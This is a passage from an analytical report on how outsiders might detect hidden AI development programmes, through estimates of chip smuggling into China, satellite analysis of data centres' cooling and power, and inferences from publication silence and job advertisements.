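A much bigger adjustment accounts for undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI has no direct measurement of it, so it looks at other financial crimes, where investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It expects a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. Its median estimate of the detection rate is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a note to the same report gives 10 to 60).

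A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this rate. Three-quarters of Supermicro's 141,000 H100-equivalents, half of Megaspeed's 111,000 and all of the remaining 30,000 come to about 191,000. Taking off a fifth leaves 153,000, so:

smuggled compute = 153,000 ÷ detection rate

If investigators and reporters find 25 per cent of the flow, the total is about 610,000 H100-equivalents. At 80 per cent it is 190,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The share found, which Epoch AI chose by analogy, could therefore account for nearly all of that range.

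The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described an order of 2,000. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each usually handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and scales up the result to include the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide because multiplying the number of sellers by their sales compounds the uncertainty in both.

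Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges that this narrows the range. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than either estimate's own lower limit because of the averaging, not because of additional evidence. The narrowing would be justified if the two estimates had unrelated errors, but both may count some of the same Supermicro servers.

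Earlier estimates give comparable figures. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, is the basis for an estimate of about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended this to 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The agreement adds less support than independent estimates would, because the ChinaTalk estimate starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale model uses many of CNAS's assumptions. Estimates can also seem to disagree because they use different units. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips, which is close to Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is higher because it is in H100-equivalents, and many of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each worth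 more than one H100.

Large-scale smuggling is therefore almost certain, but it is weak evidence of a hidden AI programme. Chinese companies want the chips for ordinary business, and selling them inside China is legal. Smuggling would be nearly as likely without a secret government project as with one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Smuggling for a secret project might also be detected much less often. Reporters found the sellers because sellers have to attract customers, but a government buying for itself would not need to advertise.

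### Gaps in the customs records

Trade statistics allow a partial check without guessing a detection rate. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion going to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of Nvidia servers, with the same prices and chip mix as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

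The direction of this gap fits smuggling well. Smugglers had good reason to mislead Malaysian officials but much less to mislead Chinese ones, because the export controls are American law. A secret government programme might leave no such gap, since the government could keep its imports out of its published figures. Trade statistics also often disagree for innocent reasons. For instance, an exporter may record the first port a shipment goes to, while the importer records where it originally came from.

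Smugglers also mislabel goods. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the shipper declared the servers as electric components. Anyone searching trade data for servers would have missed them.

Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate where chips end up worldwide. TSMC packages nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so the count starts there. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China made itself. China's share by number of chips is about 18 per cent, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("US takes over 70 per cent of global AI compute, widening its lead over China").

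Chinese companies own about 6 per cent of the world's compute according to the ownership table, which excludes smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate raises their share to about 9 per cent, close to the customs figure. This gives the smuggling estimate some support, but the periods differ, and the two studies may share assumptions because Juniewicz worked on both.

### Plans for Xinjiang and purchases by the military

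Chinese buyers sometimes state in public documents which chips they want. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on investment approvals, tenders and company filings for 39 planned data centres in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. The developers intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, most of them in a single compound in Xinjiang. They did not explain in the documents how they would get the chips.

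American officials familiar with smuggling investigations doubted the number because they knew of no network that could supply so many chips. Two former senior officials thought China had only about 25,000 restricted chips in total. Epoch AI's later estimate is many times higher, so the officials probably underestimated what smugglers could deliver. They still had good reason to doubt the plans, because a developer who wants approval or investors may list more and better chips than it can obtain. Approval does not prove that any chips have arrived, so the documents are evidence only of planning.

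The evidence of military use concerns much smaller numbers of chips. Reuters reported in October 2025 that procurement records and patents showed that China's armed forces and affiliated institutes were using or seeking Nvidia chips, including restricted models. Reuters could not establish whether the chips had left the United States before the ban. Nvidia replied that small quantities of old, second-hand chips did not enable anything new or endanger national security.

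C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, later searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, often as part of much larger contracts and through companies without the proper credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

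On these records alone, Nvidia's argument about quantity is reasonable. Fifty-six chips would fill seven ordinary AI servers, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is more than 8,000 times as many. But C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, over six months, and thinks the true number is almost certainly higher. It had the same difficulty with trade records, where it could identify 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. The gap in the Malaysian figures is more than 200 times as large.

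The purchases are good evidence that particular institutes wanted restricted chips and could get them. They don't show how large any military AI project is, because such a project could use a commercial company's data centre without buying chips. A project that the government is trying hard to hide is also unlikely to appear in a tender.

### Owning chips and using them

Even a perfect list of owners would not show who was using the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In the ownership data, rented chips count as the cloud company's. Epoch AI therefore published separate estimates in September 2026 of how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025:

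| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 30 per cent of the world's stock. Much of the rest does less conspicuous work, such as choosing advertisements and running other companies' models. OpenAI has disclosed how much power its computing uses, which helps narrow its range. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the range for Google DeepMind is wide because Google rents out much of its compute or uses it for other purposes, and outsiders do not know exactly how it divides the total.

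Companies also rent chips across borders. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's smuggling figure excludes remote use, which American rules have generally allowed. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. If a Chinese developer trains a model in Malaysia on a Singaporean company's servers, the customs count assigns the chips to Malaysia and the ownership count assigns them to "Others".

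A finished model may contain evidence, or fingerprints, of the chips its developer used. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers had found fingerprints of Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts. A fingerprint could reveal the use of chips that appear in no purchase record, but not how many there were or whether they were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

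Analysts do not know where most of the chips are. By September 2026, Epoch AI had located 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute (*AI data centers*). Some chips are not in data centres. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China. They could not be used to train models while in storage, but an H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the stockpile held nearly as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the smuggling up to the end of 2025.

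Counting purchases is least useful when the owner of a secret project already has the chips. Google could move 300,000 H100-equivalents from advertising to a secret model without buying anything or changing the sales, customs and ownership figures. Estimates of chip use would hardly help, because the range for Google DeepMind is already 1.5 million H100-equivalents wide. A government could similarly take over some of its companies' chips, although it is hard to estimate what share it could hide.

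## The buildings and electricity of AI data centres

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI mostly estimates a data centre's power from how much heat this equipment can remove, whereas Charles Reeves estimated the power of a Soviet enrichment plant from the electricity lines running into it.

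### From photographs to megawatts

Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a site from a news report, a company announcement or another database, and then look for it in satellite images. They learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times, for example. They then searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it, and recognised the design from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Epoch AI's catalogue is therefore a poor test of whether satellites could find a site that nobody had mentioned.

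Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Free images with ten-metre resolution are enough to date land clearing, but analysts need commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres to count the fans on each cooling unit.

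Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for other owners.

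One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI used these details to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute carry away about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, so the towers can remove about 212 megawatts. The close match confirms only the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at just 79 megawatts, so Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling.

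Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. Errors were smaller where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, such as one based on a known number of chips. In those cases, the model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figure. However, the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the test was not fully independent. They estimate that four out of five of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site they put at 170 megawatts, that is a range of about 120 to 240 megawatts.

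Mistaking the type of cooling can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 megawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Documents provide a check on the images. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permits list the number of generators and the power of each. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, but at the largest AI sites the backup is increasingly much smaller than the peak load. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts and based on sources such as reported capacity, cooling equipment and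 chips. It settled on 147 megawatts.

### Signs that a site is running

A finished building may still be idle. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50-megawatt building at the Vineland data centre with a reported start date of October 2025. When a drone surveyed it in March 2026, the building was complete and its rooftop cooling was in place, but thermal images indicated that it was not operating. An analyst relying on the number of cooling units and the announced date would have counted its 50 megawatts as in use.

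Moving fans are a better sign that a data centre is running. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured "ghosts" in the image. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used these ghosts to judge which of Huawei's buildings in Inner Mongolia were running. They also saw what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. A lack of visible vapour would have been weaker evidence that the tower was off, because vapour is harder to see in warm weather.

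Parked cars are weaker evidence, since construction workers and electricians drive to work too. The Federation of American Scientists says they show only that staff are probably on site. A building that runs on grid power needs a substation, but the substation may be ready months before the chips arrive, or it may serve other sites nearby. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* therefore combines several signs. In March 2026 one building there had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no vapour was visible, so the researchers did not count it as fully operational. By 12 May the building looked finished, cars were parked outside, and coloured ghosts in the image suggested that its fans were spinning.

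### Comparing Horinger with Omaha

The next step is to convert IT power into compute, which requires knowing the chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

The overheads cover the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment. For many chips, Epoch AI accounts for them by multiplying the chip's own power by 1.74. It seldom knows which chips are inside a building, so it infers them from who owns the site, when the building opened and which chips the owner had probably acquired recently, based on its estimates of chip sales and ownership.

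Cooling can provide some evidence of AI use, because modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average. Huawei's campus at Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, and the equipment did not change for at least six months, so Cottier and Bye think they are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from others.

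The other two zones have four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI reduces this to 216 megawatts because only about 76 per cent of the server racks in the wider Horinger district are reported to be in use. Three buildings, accounting for 170 megawatts, were running by August 2026. The fourth was due to start in December.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the three buildings contain about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. The number of 910Cs is plausible, since it would be about 11 per cent of all those Huawei had sold by the end of March.

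The table compares Horinger with Omaha, using Epoch AI's figures for each:

| Site | IT power, megawatts | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, three running buildings | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Omaha, first building (2024) | 79 | 40,000 | 506 |
| Omaha, second building (2024) | 79 | 48,000 | 608 |
| Omaha, third building (2026) | 79 | 111,000 | 1,405 |
| Omaha, all three | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |

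Omaha has 1.4 times as much power as Horinger but about 2.5 times as much compute. An analyst who applied Omaha's average compute per megawatt to Horinger's 170 megawatts would get 143,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 75% too high. The age of the chips explains much of the difference. Horinger gets nearly as much compute per megawatt as Omaha's first building, which opened in April 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Omaha's third building has almost three times as much compute as the first for the same power, because it assumes that Google filled the third building with newer chips.

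The Horinger figure also depends on the assumption that Huawei uses its own chips there. An Nvidia B200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including overheads, and has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. If Huawei had secretly filled the same 170 megawatts with B200s, the site would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents and would look the same from orbit. The assumption is reasonable for a site that Huawei advertises, but would be much riskier for one whose owner was trying to mislead foreign analysts.

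The Federation of American Scientists cites a late 2024 argument by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that a site's power consumption and the number and type of its chips are difficult to determine from images. Epoch AI's results suggest that they were too pessimistic about power capacity, but they still seem right about the chips.

The uncertainty is small compared with the gap between Horinger and the largest American site. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute, according to Cottier and Bye. They searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and was then the world's largest, by Epoch AI's count. Horinger, Huawei's flagship, has therefore reached that size two years later.

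A search of the main hubs could still miss a site elsewhere in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centres of all kinds, with a total capacity of over 24,000 megawatts. It also reports that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

### What images showed at Ajman and Colossus

In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had begun building a 100-megawatt site at Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists confirms that a satellite image from the day before the announcement showed the site's outline and disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel frame still looked incomplete in August. Khazna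 may have meant something narrower by the phrase, but the building was clearly less advanced than most readers would have supposed.

Khazna first said the Ajman site would be operational within 15 months, by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centres take 18 to 30 months. By April 2025 it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026, which fitted the images much better. Dated images can reveal when an owner exaggerates progress, as at Ajman, or understates it.

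At xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although in 2024 the company could get permits for only 15 temporary ones. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. In July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

The photographs of the 35 turbines were taken from an aeroplane hired to look for them, although the Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images could have shown the same thing. In May 2025 the local utility said it was supplying the site with 150 megawatts. An analyst who estimated the site's size from that figure alone would have left out whatever power the turbines were producing.

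The images gave a fairly good estimate of the planned grid supply, roughly 300 megawatts. One substation had a listed capacity of 150 megawatts, and another under construction looked about the same size. The utility later confirmed that xAI had requested 300 megawatts. The estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts.

### Detection limits by size

Ajman and Colossus are very large, and their owners had announced them. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small an unannounced site could be before outsiders would fail to notice it. They assume that each H100-equivalent draws about one kilowatt:

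| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | How well it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Resembles a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | No distinctive sign |

The chips for the largest of these sites would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a group of large towers beside a small building is suspicious. But 3 per cent of a million small buildings is 30,000, so flagging every small building with a cooling tower would produce many false alarms.

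The evidence for a limit of about 10 megawatts comes mainly from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and a program that finds 40% of small sites would still miss all four about one time in eight. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites it contained or how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

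All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think observers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, is within that range.

Better chips also weaken these limits, because satellites detect cooling rather than compute. With as much compute per megawatt as Omaha's third building, a 10-megawatt site would have about 14,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Google to open a fifth building in Omaha in July 2028, with 401,000 H100-equivalents in 79 megawatts. With that much compute per megawatt, a 10-megawatt site would have about 51,000 H100-equivalents, well over half of Horinger's present compute.

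### Steady loads from crypto mines and factories

Electricity records might reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, but the steady load of a 10-megawatt AI data centre resembles that of a crypto mine or some factories. Crypto mines run computers around the clock to earn digital currency, and smelters and chemical plants run continuously because stopping and restarting them is expensive.

Crypto mines and ordinary data centres are common enough to cause many false alarms in a search for hidden AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite official figures that put the average American crypto mine at 75 megawatts. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. The Chinese facilities that Everlyn and colleagues track average roughly 24 megawatts. A flat load of 10 megawatts is good evidence against an office block, but it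 barely helps to distinguish an AI data centre from a crypto mine or an ordinary data centre, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Heat also does not reliably distinguish AI data centres from other computing facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature hardly changes during the day, since their chips and cooling run constantly. But in December 2025 SatVu, a company with thermal imaging satellites, published a picture of hot cooling systems and substations at "a major U.S. data centre" in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The site belonged to a bitcoin mining company. The picture could show that the equipment was working, but not what it was computing, because AI servers would have produced much the same heat.

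Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records because the two kinds of evidence are independent. The combination should work well for telling an AI data centre from a smelter, which has a steady load but no rows of chillers. It would work less well for a crypto mine, which may have both. To tell a mine from an AI data centre, an observer would probably need a site visit, a purchase record or information from someone who worked there.

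Generating electricity on site keeps a data centre out of the utility's records, and building underground hides its roof from view. The data centre must still release its heat, however, and the digging and fuel supply may attract attention. Ground sensors can detect vibration from underground fans and compressors, but only if someone places them near the site. They can therefore help to confirm a suspicion about a particular site, but they are no use for searching a whole country.

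### The claim about Beijing Military City

Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex in south-west Beijing could conceal a huge data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Webster cites Financial Times reporting that the complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction, which is central to the claim. The complex also has room to expand, strict security, and a nearby lake that could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat.

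These features would make the complex a suitable place for a secret data centre, but they are weak evidence that it contains one. Webster thinks the complex probably does serve as a protected command centre. An army building a command centre on that scale would want the land, guards and tunnels anyway, and the lake would be there in either case. The features are therefore about equally likely with or without an AI centre, which makes their likelihood ratio close to 1. Webster also argues that training works best on a single large campus, because chips at distant sites lose time exchanging data. That gives a secret programme a reason to want a large site, but not this one in particular, since China has many.

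Webster reports no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the complex, after what the article calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. Finding nothing should lower the odds slightly. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 100 that such a complex hides an AI centre. If a quick review would spot signs at one hidden centre in five, and never at a plain command centre, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and the odds fall to 1 to 125. If a thorough search would find three in five, its failure would lower them to 1 to 250. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

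Webster adds that the Chinese government would try to conceal any evidence. The lack of evidence is therefore not proof of absence, but it doesn't support the claim either. A new substation able to supply several hundred megawatts would be much more informative, because a command centre would have little use for that much power.

### Users, purposes and results

Developers rent chips, so a building's owner is often not its user. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Anyone who assumed that the owner was using the chips would have credited the compute to the wrong developer. Google owns the chips at Omaha, and Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user but calls this identification speculative.

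A building also looks the same whether its chips are training a model or serving customers, but its electricity use might help to distinguish the two. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips switch together between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for detecting this rhythm even as its frequency drifts. The researchers had no real measurements and tested the method on artificial data. The method needs readings from a power meter, so it would be more useful to an inspector than to someone with only satellite images.

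A data centre's building and power supply do not show how good the models trained there are, and a failed training run can use as much electricity as a successful one.

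## Hiring and publication silence at AI companies

Buildings and power supplies reveal little about what researchers have discovered, so outsiders also watch what AI companies publish and whom they employ. In 1942 Georgy Flerov inferred a secret bomb project after noticing that papers on fission had stopped appearing. The same inference works badly for AI companies because most now keep their methods secret for ordinary commercial reasons. Job advertisements have revealed more, though mainly about projects the companies were not trying hard to hide.

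### How AI companies came to publish less

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes what the model could do but leaves out its size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had a longer tradition of open research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The laboratory introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025). DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing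 research.

Companies also became slower to document the models they released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025). Stanford HAI notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

The most systematic measure of this change is an annual index that scores developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The average fell partly because the researchers made the criteria harder and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. But some companies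 also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Chinese developers still publish a good deal, including the files of many of their models, which anyone can download and test. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) mention in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that Z.ai released an image model early in 2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese chips. However, developers can release a model without explaining how they made it. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release model files, yet DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged only 30 points in the 2025 index.

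What AI companies do publish can be very useful to outsiders. DeepSeek disclosed in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Those chips would need only two or three megawatts, and a satellite search might well miss a data centre of that size.

Even a full account of a training run leaves out most of the research behind it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, spend less than 30 per cent of their research and development compute on final training runs. At that rate, a company's total research and development compute is more than three times what its final training runs use.

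### When silence is informative

Flerov's evidence was strong because nuclear physicists normally published. AI companies have a commercial reason to withhold their methods whether or not they have made a breakthrough. Suppose 95 in 100 companies with a hidden breakthrough would keep quiet about their methods, and so would 90 in 100 companies without one. The likelihood ratio is then 95/90, or about 1.06. An observer who starts with odds of 1 to 20 that a silent company has a hidden breakthrough should move only to about 1 to 19.

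Companies may also withhold research to hide weaknesses. Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times the laboratory was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. An outsider who notices only that a paper is missing cannot tell which of these reasons applies.

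Silence is more informative when it departs from a company's own habits. If a laboratory keeps publishing on nine topics but abruptly stops on the tenth, a general policy of secrecy does not explain the difference. The same is true if one researcher stops publishing while close colleagues continue. A Chinese developer that usually releases its models openly would also stand out more than OpenAI if it stopped, although it might simply want to charge for them.

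Some publication gaps will appear by chance. If a laboratory usually publishes five papers a year on a narrow topic, at random times, the probability of a year with none is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent. An analyst who follows 200 such topics across the industry should therefore expect one or two to have no papers in any given year, even if nobody is hiding anything. Real papers cluster around conference deadlines, which makes gaps more common. The analyst would do better to choose a few important topics in advance, and to allow for embargoes like DeepMind's, which could halt papers on a topic for six months even if the laboratory had discovered nothing new.

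Reorganisations are another innocent explanation. AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 named authors, and Nolan reports that 13 have since left the company. According to the Financial Times, DeepMind also reassigned most of the original authors in the year to July 2026, some to Gemini and others to subjects such as genomics and nuclear fusion. An observer might have mistaken their disappearance from research on protein structure for a sign of a secret advance in the field.

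The IAEA systematically reads scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests adapting the practice to AI, but expects it to work mainly against people who break rules openly. Reading the literature would not help detect a discovery on an entirely new subject, like GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography. There is also no well-documented case of anyone finding a hidden AI project from a gap in publication.

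### What job advertisements revealed

In several documented cases, people have used job advertisements to infer what an AI company was planning. A company that needs an unusual skill has to describe it to applicants, and the description may reveal a product or a supplier.

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the open positions at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. They sorted the positions by purpose, compared the numbers with the previous year's where possible, and read the descriptions for clues about products. Fifteen of OpenAI's advertisements concerned a consumer device. One was for an engineer to build imaging systems for portable, battery-powered hardware. Another concerned running AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned a custom chip. Denain and Hutcheson concluded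 that OpenAI was probably developing a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. Two hardware and operations jobs in Singapore suggested that it was moving towards manufacturing.

Researchers found 21 positions in OpenAI's own chip programme. They found no comparable positions at Anthropic, which instead wanted people to oversee data centres that other firms would design and build. DeepMind had nine robotics positions, whose descriptions suggested a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

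These are reasonable inferences about direction, because few companies would recruit camera engineers without planning a camera. Job advertisements are much weaker evidence of a programme's size. Denain and Hutcheson point out that 20 vacancies could belong to a large, growing team or to one that does not exist yet, and that a single advertisement might lead to ten hires or none.

Wu and colleagues used the same method on six Chinese companies in June. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, advertised for an engineer to speed up its models with software made specifically for Nvidia chips, which is strong evidence that it was still using those chips. Another advertisement favoured applicants who knew Huawei's Ascend chips or those of Cambricon, another Chinese maker, so ByteDance was at least exploring Chinese alternatives. The advertisements did not show how many chips of each kind it had. Wu and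 colleagues also looked for signs that Chinese companies were renting compute abroad and found none. That is weak evidence against such rentals, since a company can rent foreign servers without mentioning them in a job advertisement.

DeepSeek's advertisements allow a partial test of the method, because analysts published their interpretations before the company announced its plans:

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Interpretation or event |
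|---|---|---|
| January | Advertisements for work on search and persistent agents | Media reports suggested a move into AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user |
| March | 17 new positions, several for agent specialists | Bloomberg reported a shift towards agents |
| July | Advertisements for engineers who can find and exploit software flaws | The Strategist predicted a coding agent with cybersecurity skills |
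| September | A public call for 150 engineers | The head of a newly formed agent team announced the recruitment |

KrASIA's *DeepSeek eyes AI agents, search* summarises the January reports, and Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the March advertisements. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* reports the September announcement, which supports the inference about agents. This was not a very demanding test, because MiniMax and Alibaba were already building agents, and an analyst who had read none of the advertisements could have guessed that DeepSeek would follow.

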